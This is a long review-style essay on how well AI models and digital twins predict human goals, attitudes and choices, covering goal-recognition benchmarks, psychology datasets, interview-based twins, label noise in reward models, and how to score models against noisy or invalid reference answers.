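People scored 93% and the best model 84% on 584 multiple-choice questions that could be answered from video and sound alone. The questions were about recordings on which annotators had agreed almost perfectly, and the wrong options resembled the right one. When the wrong options were clearly different, people scored 97% and the best model 91%. The researchers didn't test people on the recordings that required a calendar or a history of past behaviour.

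Models did much worse when they had to write the goal themselves instead of choosing it from a list. On the full dataset, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, chose the right goal 88% of the time but scored only 55% on the goals it wrote. That score is an average of marks given by another language model, which gave each answer 1 if it was very relevant, ½ if it was borderline and 0 if it was irrelevant. Veerabadran and colleagues describe the result as producing relevant goals 55% of the time, but the same average could mean that as few as 10% of the answers were very relevant and the rest borderline, or that 55% were very relevant and the rest irrelevant.

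The marking is also uncertain. When human raters compared two proposed goals for the same video, they agreed on which was more relevant, or that both were equally relevant, only 75% of the time. The model that did the marking agreed with them 77% of the time. Even in a scripted scene, several goals may be reasonable, and the scriptwriter chose only one.

Some examples from Stanford AIMS Lab's *WAGIBench*, a web page that ranks models on the benchmark, suggest the scoring can be too generous. In one recording, someone takes a fish-oil capsule as a reminder goes off. The only option that fits is to set a daily reminder to take the capsules. One model proposed making a note that the person had taken some pills, which is sensible. Another mistook a piece of paper for a lottery ticket and proposed checking whether it had won. Both answers scored 1.

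Models have improved a great deal since these tests. Stanford AIMS Lab ranks only eight models, including Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 and several older ones, so the ranking can't show how well current models would do. Some of the old failures also had causes that newer systems may avoid. None of the models that Veerabadran and colleagues tested could process sound, so they relied on transcripts. In one recording, a man said he was looking for his keys, but the transcript was blank and the model missed his goal.

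### Millions of choices in experiments

Psychologists have set people tasks for more than a century, and researchers now combine the results to train models of human choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced Psych-101 in *Centaur*. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They picked experiments that had public records of every choice, would lose little when written out as text, and together covered a wide range of subjects. They transcribed each experiment by hand so that a language model could read the instructions and a participant's whole session.

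Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making, includes little information about each participant, and is strongly biased towards educated people in rich Western countries. Its successor, Psych-201, the dataset from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, is 3.5 times as large, gives more details about each participant, and includes more studies of children and of different cultures.

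The instructions in many of the experiments include a goal. One transcript in Psych-101 comes from a task with two slot machines, where the stated goal is to win the most points. In each game, the participant plays four times as instructed, then makes either one or six free choices. The machines change from game to game.

In the first game, one machine gave 73 and 68 points in the instructed rounds, and the other gave 91 and 95. The participant then chose the worse machine in four of the six free rounds, possibly to learn more about it. In the seventh game, one machine had given 53 and 59 points and the other 80 and 99, and the participant again chose the worse one. That game had only one free round, so nothing learned from the choice could have helped later. The participant may have forgotten which machine was better, pressed the wrong key or stopped caring about points. Six of the first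 ten games had a single free round, and in two of those six the participant chose the machine with the lower average.

The transcript includes the goal the experimenter set, and the participant's choices show how closely they followed it. The transcript doesn't show which other goal, if any, interfered. The instructions mention points but not whether they were worth money, so a reader can't tell whether the task met Smith's conditions.

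Other transcripts include no mention of a payoff. In one experiment, people press a button when they see one colour and do nothing when they see another, for 350 rounds. In another, they repeat lists of digits. In an example from Psych-201, they judge whether words such as "airport" are real. People with different reasons for taking part would probably respond similarly in these tasks.

How people respond to payoffs can still reveal some lasting differences between them. In a card game in Psych-101, participants win points for each good card they turn over and can stop whenever they like, but a bad card costs them points and ends the round. If the nurse turns over more cards than most people do at the same odds, she may be more willing to take risks. That could help predict how she would pursue a goal, such as whether she would resign before finding another job, but not whether she wants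 to leave.

Some large collections don't assign people goals. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) introduced SocSci210, which holds 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 studies, mostly from nationally representative samples. An AI agent converted each study into descriptions of the participant, what the participant saw and the response. In studies like these, people often read one version of a text and then give their own opinion, but the records have no field for their goals. The answers can also have all the faults of other survey answers.

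### What assigned goals leave out

People can commit seriously to a goal that someone else gives them. In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people try less hard when they have no say in setting the goal. They ran joint experiments with Edwin Locke as mediator and published the results in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from how the experimenters had presented the goal. People tried less hard when an experimenter curtly told them what to achieve, but not when the experimenter also gave a reason. A dataset of assigned goals should therefore include the exact instructions, since these affect whether people actually pursue the goal recorded for them.

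But an assigned goal differs from the nurse's own goals, even when she commits to it for an hour. She has wanted to live near her mother for years, but she also wants better pay, and she has never worked out how many dollars a month she would give up to live closer. In the bargaining game, a hat is worth exactly two points, and she stops caring about hats when the session ends. A model trained only on such games would get examples of people weighing goals with known values, but none of people discovering what their goals are worth to them.

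Assigned goals also remove the problems that make real goals hard to record. Participants do not need to hide the goal from the researcher who assigned it, the goal stays the same until the task ends, and it is written down in front of them. The data can therefore show how people conceal a goal from an opponent, but not how they skip a survey question about their goals, change their minds over a year or fail to notice their own motives.

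Researchers can write some of these complications into the task. *StreamVibe* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that watch video and offer help, includes goals that people revise, extend or interrupt partway through. Gemini 3.8 Flash, an AI model, identifies the moments when help would be useful and supplies reference answers. The benchmark can test whether an assistant notices a change of plan, but its designers construct the changes, so it can't show how often people change their plans in ordinary life, or why.

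### From scripts to ordinary life

Tests on unscripted behaviour have the opposite weakness, because someone has to guess the goals. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 32 videos that people had recorded with head-mounted cameras during activities such as cooking and gardening. Annotators divided the videos into 3,014 short steps and wrote down what the person was trying to do in each one, how it served the larger task and what came next. Models saw each step only up to the moment before its result became clear.

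On a sample of 320 steps, people scored 70.7 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators, and the best model scored 16.9 points lower. Several of the models were from 2026, so at least some recent ones still trailed people on this task. These scores aren't comparable with WAGIBench's, because the tasks and marking differ. The scores also measure agreement with an annotator's guess about the person behind the camera, and that guess may be wrong. The human participants thought about a third of the steps had more than one reasonable answer for the next action.

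Models may also reach the right answer without following what the person is doing. Pan and colleagues tested four models more closely, and three did better with a single frame from the end of a step than with the whole clip in order. Adding the previous 15 seconds made three of the four worse. A model can guess from one frame of a knife beside an onion that someone wants to chop the onion, but it would be much harder to guess from one frame why the nurse is looking at a job advertisement.

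None of these studies trained a model on assigned goals and then tested whether it had become better at recognising people's own goals. The nearest evidence is that Centaur, a language model trained on Psych-101, predicts people's choices better than the model it started from, even in some experiments it was not trained on. But the people in those experiments were also doing tasks that researchers had given them. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) likewise tests models on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were not in their training data. Ten of these are decision-making tasks, slot-machine games or problems that require a series of choices. Success on them shows that a model can handle a new task of a familiar kind, but not that it can tell what the nurse wants when nobody has given her a task.

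## What do AI models learn from people's accounts of themselves?

Researchers can ask people about their own lives, rather than assigning them a goal, and give each person's answers to a language model. They call the model a digital twin when it is used to answer new questions as that person would. The best twins are now fairly good at predicting what people say about politics, religion and their own personalities. But giving twins more information about people hasn't made them better at predicting what those people do when money is at stake.

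### Predicting what people say

Park, Zou and colleagues built AI twins of 1,052 US adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and updated the results with newer models in November 2026. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, following a script about life stories and views on society and adding its own follow-up questions. Participants then took the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances), completed a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

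Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, then answered as each participant. It never received the person's answer to the question it was predicting, and the researchers dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The table shows how often each kind of prediction matched the person's answer on 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Basis for the prediction | Matching answers |
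|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and party | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting people's answers from demographics alone was barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey closed about 65% of the gap between that accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers.

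Some of this came from finding answers in the transcript. The answer to about one survey question in ten appeared in the interview, and the answer to about four in ten could be inferred from it. If someone mentions that she is a full-time student, for example, she probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A shorter interview might therefore do almost as well, although scattered pieces of a two-hour conversation cover more subjects than a 24-minute interview would.

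These scores compare what people say in one place with what they say in another. If the nurse tells the interviewer that she works to care for patients, and writes the same in a survey, a twin that repeats it gets a perfect score, even if she is hiding her wish for better pay or has never noticed her need for recognition. A score of 72.8% is good evidence that a twin can reproduce a person's account of themselves, but not that the account is true.

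Outsiders can't fully check the work either, because Park and colleagues haven't released the interviews. Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that simulates people, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### Predicting what people do with money

The paid games provide a check that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone who has no say. The others involve trusting another player, returning trust, cooperating and paying into a shared pot. The rules fix what each choice pays, but not how much a player cares about the other person, so her choices are evidence of her motives.

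Park and colleagues put each choice on a scale from 0 to 1. If a player gave away 30% of her money and her twin gave away 59%, the error would be 0.29.

| Basis for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| The sample's average choice in each game | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| The interview | 0.28 |
| The interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

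None of the twins clearly beat the sample average, and the differences among them could easily be due to chance. But when measured by how well their choices correlated with the players' choices, twins with both interviews and survey answers did significantly worse than twins with demographics alone.

One possible reason is that people's accounts of themselves omit what motivates them when they have something to lose. A person may sincerely describe herself as generous and still keep most of the money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how those values affect their behaviour under different incentives. If so, longer interviews of the same kind won't help.

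A less worrying possibility is that the interviewer never asked the right question. The script covers subjects such as childhood, family and experiences of arrest, which may have little to do with how someone splits $10 with a stranger. The researchers suggest also asking people how they would divide imaginary sums between themselves and others. The experiments on choosing homes give this idea some support, because people who were asked about the choices they had just made reported accurately what mattered to them, though they weren't giving up real money.

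The model may also have overestimated how rational people are. The twins' choices were closer to the ones that would earn the most money than the players' choices were, and adding interviews and survey answers did not change this. Park and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to this tendency.

Another of their experiments helps to weigh these explanations. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers and choices, so it no longer had to guess how people in general play these games. Its error was 0.24 when it had interviews and survey answers, and 0.25 when it had only demographics. Mistaken expectations about people in general therefore probably caused some of the original error, but the self-reports still barely reduced it.

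Even the lower error is little evidence that the fine-tuned model can tell individuals apart, because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Suppose 80% of players cooperate in a game where each player either cooperates (1) or does not (0). Predicting 1 for everyone gives an average error of 0.20, while predicting the average, 0.8, gives 0.32. A model can therefore have a lower error than the sample average without using any information about the individual.

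Excessive rationality is thus only part of the problem, and the study can't show whether the rest comes from the limits of self-report or from questions that weren't asked. Asking players beforehand how they would divide the money would help separate these two explanations.

### Why another study of twins looks so much worse

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each digital twin a person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other subjects. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as how willing they were to share an article or apply for a job. Accuracy depends on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

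| What the twin had | Accuracy | Average correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model's general knowledge only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The difference in accuracy between demographics and the full set of answers could easily be due to chance. The full set improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' averages were also off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues estimate that a survey of about ten people would give a roughly equally accurate average.

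The scoring explains part of the contrast with the results of Park and colleagues. When nearly correct answers earn most of the marks, an answer close to the average scores well, so a better twin can score only slightly higher. The studies also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, while the earlier version of the interview study calculated them across questions for each person.

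Suppose one nurse rates the importance of pay at 8 and of free parking at 2, while another rates them at 7 and 3. A twin that answers 7 for pay and 3 for parking when imitating either nurse puts the two in the right order for both. Across many such questions, its answers would correlate highly with each nurse's, even though it gives the same answers for both. Something similar probably explains a result for personality traits in the interview study. Twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with participants, but their average error was no lower than if they had given everyone the average score.

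Scoring can't explain all of the results, though. On the General Social Survey, twins given interviews and survey answers matched people's answers 13.5 percentage points more often than the most common answer did, which they could do only by telling people apart.

The subject of the questions probably matters a good deal. In the interview study, twins answered questions about politics, religion and work after receiving the person's views on similar matters. Peng and colleagues mostly tested their twins on new material that may have had little to do with people's earlier answers.

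In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. Like Peng and colleagues, they calculated correlations across people for each question, but their best result was 0.59. The twins improved as they were given more answers, with most of the gain coming from the most informative three-quarters of the answers. A twin given the nurse's views on her pay and hours may therefore predict her opinion of a new shift pattern quite well, but still be useless for predicting which articles she shares.

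However, asking people relevant questions may not be enough for a model to predict how they play games for money. Peng and colleagues included answers to 34 questions on economic preferences in the data for their digital twins, but still list being too rational as one of the twins' five main faults.

### Why more information adds so little

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examines what a twin would have to learn about someone. Suppose nurses rate the importance of better pay at 6 out of 10 on average, and one nurse answers 9. Of the 3-point difference, half a point might be chance and would disappear if she answered again. Another half a point might come from a habit of rating everything highly. The remaining 2 points would reflect what she thinks about pay in particular.

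To measure these parts, Ahn and colleagues used the answers of about 2,000 people who had answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. They divided up the variation around each question's average as follows:

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The person's lasting response to the particular question | 54.8% |
| Chance and passing changes | 38.8% |
| The person's general tendency to answer high or low | 6.4% |

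The twins captured only about a tenth of people's lasting responses to particular questions, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%. Broad facts about someone's age or personality are little help in predicting their answers to most specific questions, so adding more of them doesn't help much. The twins did much better on questions about which policies people supported than on other subjects, which again suggests that they need closely related information.

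Ahn and colleagues predicted each person's answer with the average of everyone else's answers, using no AI or information about the person. These averages were more accurate than the twins in all four datasets the researchers examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is a little unfair, since a researcher who already has everyone else's answers has less need for twins. But it shows how a twin can score well on accuracy while capturing almost nothing about the person it imitates.

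The records did contain some information that the twins did not use. When Ahn and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on other people's answers to the same questions, it explained 9.0% of the variation around the averages in the 19 studies, compared with 4.4% for the best twins. Even 9.0% is far below the roughly 61% that seems to be stable, so much of what makes people differ is probably missing from the records. The newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than GPT-4.1, which the best twins used, though all three are older than Claude Opus 5.5.

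Fine-tuning on people's earlier answers made the twins' answers more varied but less accurate. Their spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the typical gap between the twins' average answer to a question and the human average grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100. The twins also captured less than half as much of people's responses to particular questions as they had before. A researcher who checked only the spread would have thought the training had worked.

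This suggests that unusual goals are hard to infer from a general profile. The nurse's age, post and personality scores are unlikely to be enough for a twin to predict that she wants to live near her mother. It would probably need a record of something she said or did.

### When only the totals matter

Twins can get totals wrong, which might matter more to a hospital planning its rotas than errors about individual nurses. Aaron Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested whether twins could replace poll respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially frequent errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some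 answers look nearly universal.

Park and colleagues found similar faults, but also found that richer data roughly halved most of them:

| Measure | Twins with demographics | Twins with interviews and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

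Twins of nurses could make these mistakes about goals. Their answers might show nearly all young nurses wanting more money and nearly all older ones wanting shorter hours, when each group includes some who want money and some who want shorter hours. Rare goals could vanish from the results. And if the hospital tested a pay rise on the twins first, it might expect an effect several times larger than the real one.

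### Is next-word prediction the obstacle?

Wang and colleagues expect next-word prediction to model incentives poorly even with the right data, because behaviour driven by incentives depends on subtle links between past experiences, emotions and expected outcomes. They think simulating it would take a model that can understand and rank internal goals. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) makes the related argument that a language model estimates how likely each possible next word is and picks one at random according to those odds, with no explicit regard for meaning or truth. The paper also reports that models don't react as people do when a small rewording changes what a question means.

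Training a model to predict the next word can teach it anything that helps with the prediction. Suppose a transcript describes two slot machines and their payouts, and the next word is the machine that a participant chose. To predict that word well, the model has to learn how people respond to payouts. The Centaur model learned this way from the Psych-101 dataset, and Kinzinger and Hartmann note that its predictions improved even for new people, tasks and domains. This is strong evidence that next-word prediction can teach a model something about incentives, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model about goals that nobody has written down.

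Results from the fine-tuned Qwen model suggest the same for attitudes. When the model had interviews and survey answers, fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0% to 75.2%, closer to people's own consistency than any other method. With demographics alone, the fine-tuned model reached only 62.2%, so the training worked well only when the model had detailed information about the person. A conventional statistical method that learned from demographics and survey answers, but not interviews, reached 72.6%.

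In the paid games, the same model hardly distinguished between people, as Wang and colleagues might have predicted. But this doesn't show that next-word prediction was the cause, because the interviews and surveys may not contain the information that any training method would need to tell people apart.

There is also evidence that the later stages of training do more harm than next-word prediction. Developers first produce a base model, mainly by training it to predict text, and then post-train it to follow requests, reason correctly and so on. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* compares many models on Psych-201 and finds that post-training consistently makes them worse at predicting what people do, across model families, sizes and kinds of post-training. This suggests that next-word prediction is not the main obstacle, since base models should then do worst.

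Post-training might also explain why the twins were too rational in the paid games. Training in reasoning, for example, teaches models to give correct answers, but a good simulation has to reproduce people's mistakes and generosity. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models overpredict rational behaviour, and that post-trained models predict opinions far worse than base models do. Claude Opus 5.5 is post-trained, but Park and colleagues didn't compare it with its base model, so this explanation is untested for their games.

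The preference data used in RLHF may also contribute. When the nurse compares two replies from a chatbot, she presumably picks the more useful one, even if it sounds nothing like what she would say herself. Her choice shows what she wants from an assistant, so training a model on millions of such choices may make it more helpful but less able to imitate a nurse.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

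Some of these choices are wrong, or at least don't reflect what people want, which is a problem for building an assistant. Wu, whose annotators rarely noticed when he swapped their choices, also tested how much damage wrong labels do. He took 160,800 human comparisons of chatbot replies, reversed some of the labels at random, and trained reward models on the altered data.

One measure of success was how much higher, on average, the reward model scored the reply people had chosen than the one they had rejected. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this gap for a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it for a model with 2 billion parameters took 32.6%. But developers usually check accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed.

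The formula that reward models use shows how the lead can shrink while accuracy stays almost the same. If people prefer A to B with probability p, and a share c of the labels are reversed, the data will show A winning with probability

(1 − c)p + c(1 − p).

Suppose reply A should score two points higher than reply B, so that people choose A 88% of the time. If 20% of the labels are then reversed at random, A wins about 73% of the recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of only one point. A is still ahead, so accuracy doesn't change. Random errors can't put B ahead on average unless they reverse more than half the labels.

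Smaller leads do no harm by themselves, since the best reply still ranks first if all the leads shrink in proportion. But some replies also changed order. With 10% of the labels reversed, the small model switched its preference on about 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy barely changed because roughly 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

Wu then used the small reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, and judged their picks with the model trained on the original labels. The more labels he had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Yet even that reward model gave its picks higher scores when it had more replies to choose from, since adding replies can't lower the highest score. A developer who watched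 only that score would think the system was improving.

Errors did much more harm when they fell on close cases. With 30% of the labels reversed, the small model's preferences differed from those of the model trained on the original labels as follows:

| Which labels were reversed | Test pairs on which the preference changed |
|---|---|
| A random 30% | 20% |
| The 30% with the clearest difference between replies | 23% |
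| The 30% with the smallest difference | 40% |

Random errors are spread thinly enough that correct labels outnumber them. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, 300 of them close. If 300 errors fall at random, about 90 of the close comparisons will have wrong labels and 210 will have correct ones, so the model can still learn the correct pattern. If all 300 errors fall on the close comparisons, the model has no correct labels for close comparisons to learn from.

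Errors on clear cases were just as concentrated but did less harm, so concentration alone can't explain the difference. Wu suggests that a reward model learns more from close pairs. During training, each label changes the scores in proportion to how unexpected it is. A choice between equally good replies counts for 0.50, while choosing a reply that leads by two points, as expected, counts for 0.12. But a reversed label on that clear pair would count for 0.88, so Wu's explanation is incomplete. Perhaps the model still learned the more obvious differences between good and bad replies from the remaining pairs.

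Ordinary indecision does less damage than this experiment might suggest. In the kidney study, people wavered on hard choices rather than reliably picking the patient they cared about less. If annotators waver in the same way between two good replies, their labels will split about evenly, and the reward model will correctly learn that the replies are about equally good. The kind of harm Wu found would occur only if something pushed most of the close calls in the same wrong direction.

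Flattery could do this if thousands of people who can't decide between two drafts of a job application pick the one that praises them, as the nurse did. Asking them to choose again would probably produce the same answers, but asking which draft is more likely to get them an interview might produce different ones.

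## How can a model be scored when the reference answers may be wrong?

A reference answer can be wrong at random, or wrong in the same way every time. Researchers can estimate the random errors by asking people again, then allow for them when scoring a model. But asking again doesn't reveal consistent errors, so those need other checks.

### Comparing a model with people's own consistency

If people contradict themselves on a fifth of the questions, it seems unfair to expect a model to match all their answers. Researchers therefore often report normalised accuracy, which is a model's accuracy divided by people's retest agreement. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, the best twins matched 72.8% of people's survey answers, and people repeated 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later. The twins' normalised accuracy was 72.8 / 79.5, or 92%.

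That sounds nearly perfect. But giving everyone the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time, which is a normalised accuracy of 75% with no information about the individual. Even random guessing would get 44%. A fairer scale starts from the most common answer:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

On this scale, the twins covered about two-thirds of the distance between knowing nothing about a person and matching that person's own consistency.

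Whether a model looks useful can depend on the baseline it is scored against. When Ahn and colleagues rescored twins of about 2,000 people, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, but predicting the average of other people's answers reached 92.6%. On a scale where predicting that average scores zero, these twins would score below zero. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of people. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and by the reviewers' count, none of those six checked how well the average answer would have done.

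### Why a model can beat retest agreement

It is tempting to treat retest agreement as the best score any model could get. But a retest compares one noisy answer with another, and a model's predictions don't have to be noisy. Suppose that when someone asks the nurse whether she would move for better pay, she says yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time, depending on her day. Two of her answers agree if both are yes or both are no, which happens

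0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the time. A model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 110%.

The survey that Park and colleagues used had 52 questions with two possible answers, and people who took it twice gave the same answer to these questions 88.4% of the time. If everyone were equally inconsistent, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would score about 94%. If some people were always consistent and the rest answered at random, it would score only 88.4%. The best possible score is between these two figures, assuming that nobody's views really changed and nobody repeated their first answer from memory. The twins scored 83.8%, which is between 89% and 95% of the best possible score.

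This matters most when a model comes close to people's own consistency. On 18 questions whose options had no natural order, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 85.7% and people scored 86.0%. The model's normalised accuracy is therefore almost 100%, but it could still have room to improve.

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ratings by several people. One of its benchmarks is how well a typical rater agrees with the average of the others. Another, higher benchmark is how well an ideal model with no noise of its own would agree with the average.

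Retest agreement also depends on how long researchers wait before asking the same questions again. Park and colleagues could compare people's consistency over two weeks with earlier reliability estimates, based on interviews two years apart, for 131 questions. Consistency was higher over two weeks for 108 of them. A longer wait would probably have lowered retest agreement and so raised the twins' normalised accuracy, even if the twins stayed the same.

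### Correcting correlations for random error

Correlations have a standard correction for random error, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. It starts from this relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

On 76 survey questions with ordered answers, the best twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's. People's two rounds of answers correlated at 0.76, and two runs of the twins at about 0.98. The corrected correlation is therefore

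0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98) = 0.74.

Dividing 0.64 by 0.76, by analogy with normalised accuracy, would give 0.84, which is too high. The division corrects for people's random error twice, but that error enters the comparison with the twins only once. The formula also gives the highest correlation a noise-free model could reach, which is the square root of people's reliability. Here that is 0.87, well above the retest correlation of 0.76.

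The correction can show whether noisy answers explain a poor result. In the paid games, players' choices had an average correlation of 0.44 with their choices in the same game two weeks later, so a noise-free model could reach about 0.66. Twins with interviews reached 0.11, or 0.19 after correction. The players' inconsistency therefore explains only a little of the twins' low score.

Spearman's correction assumes that errors are random and unrelated to one another. That may not quite hold for these twins, because people took the survey after the interview, and a passing mood could have affected both. The twins would then get credit for predicting the mood. (Park and colleagues also scored the twins against the survey answers from two weeks later, and the ranking of the different kinds of twins stayed the same.)

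The correction also depends on accurate reliability estimates. People who remember their earlier answers appear more reliable than they are, which makes the correction too small. Real changes in people's views make them appear less reliable, which makes the corrected correlation too high. Collecting three rounds of answers can help separate change from error. Park and colleagues also note that accuracy has no correction of this kind, so they calculated correlations as well.

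### Across questions or across people

A twin can score well on a correlation across questions just by giving the most common answers, as in the example of the two nurses who rated pay and parking. It has to predict how people's answers differ to score well on a correlation across people.

In the paid games, the two measures rank the twins in opposite orders:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation across the five games, for each player | Correlation across players, within each game |
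|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The middle column mostly reflects which games produce larger numbers, because the games use different scales. A twin can predict this without any information about the player. Twins given interviews and survey answers did worse on this measure. They were slightly better at telling players apart, but still poor at it.

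*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found a similar gap with several other language models. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and were no better than chance on about half the tasks.

To test whether a model can tell people apart, researchers can subtract the average answer to each question before comparing the model's predictions with people's answers. The twins that reached 89.0% of retest accuracy explained only 5.3% of the remaining variation, while a perfect model could have explained about 61%. Researchers can also shuffle the predictions among participants. When Ahn and colleagues did this with twins from a different dataset, the share of variation explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing, which shows that those twins contained some real information about each person, but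 not much.

A simulation that only has to represent a population can match the totals for every question and still combine the answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half of all nurses want more money and will work nights for it, while the other half want more free time and refuse nights. A simulation could get the share who want more money and the share who refuse nights right, yet still include many nurses who want more money but refuse nights.

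Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this with 100 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured how far each real respondent's answers were from those of the most similar simulated respondent, and focused on the respondents whom the simulation matched worst. They divided this distance by the same distance among real people, so a second sample of real people would score about 1. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple program that drew each answer separately from the real respondents' totals for that question did better, at 1.16, even though it wasn't designed to produce believable people. However, it had the advantage of using totals from the same respondents it was tested on.

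### When the errors are steady

The corrections for random error treat a person's usual answer as the truth. Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 nurses mainly want better pay, that 300 of them always write "care for patients" instead, and that everyone else answers honestly. Retest agreement is 100%, so normalised accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy, and Spearman's formula finds no random error in the answers to correct. Three models would score as follows:

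| What the model predicts | Matches the recorded answers | Matches the true goals |
|---|---|---|
| Each nurse's recorded answer | 100% | 70% |
| "Patients" for everyone | 90% | 60% |
| Each nurse's true goal | 70% | 100% |

When the models are scored against the recorded answers, the one that is right about every nurse comes last, behind one that predicts the same answer for every nurse. The result would be the same if the 300 nurses were sincerely wrong about their own motives. In either case, their answers are perfectly reliable but not valid.

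A model's consistency is no better evidence that its answers are right. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr repeated a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They collected three samples of real people and generated 21 simulated samples with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They scored how consistent each kind of sample's results were from wave to wave, and how well the simulated results matched those of real people.

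The average consistency score was 0.59 when a model generated a whole batch of respondents from a single prompt, and 0.75 when it generated them one after another. First creating a varied set of characters and then expanding it into a larger sample raised the score to 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for real people. But agreement with real people stayed below 0.50 in nearly every version, so a researcher who looked only at consistency would have thought wrongly that the last method had nearly solved the problem.

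In a test with 200 participants from the interview study, the twins gave the same survey answer in two runs about 95% of the time, while the people they imitated repeated their own answers 80% of the time over two weeks.

### Scoring against what people say they will buy

Companies may decide which products to launch based on surveys of what people say they would buy, so they have a practical reason to care whether reference answers are valid. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, tested whether language models could replace the people in such surveys. The study used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had each looked at an idea for a personal care product and rated how likely they were to buy it, from 1 to 5.

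The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two older models, the age, gender and other details of each participant. When asked for a number, the models usually gave a 3, the middle of the scale, whereas most people had answered 4 or 5. The researchers then asked the models for a short written reply. They used another model to measure how close the reply's meaning was to each of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and converted these measurements into a spread of ratings. The resulting ratings were much closer to people's.

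Researchers compared each product's average rating from survey participants with its average from simulated consumers. To estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, they randomly split each survey's participants in half 2,000 times and checked how well the two halves agreed about the 57 products. The simulated consumers reached 90% of that estimated maximum.

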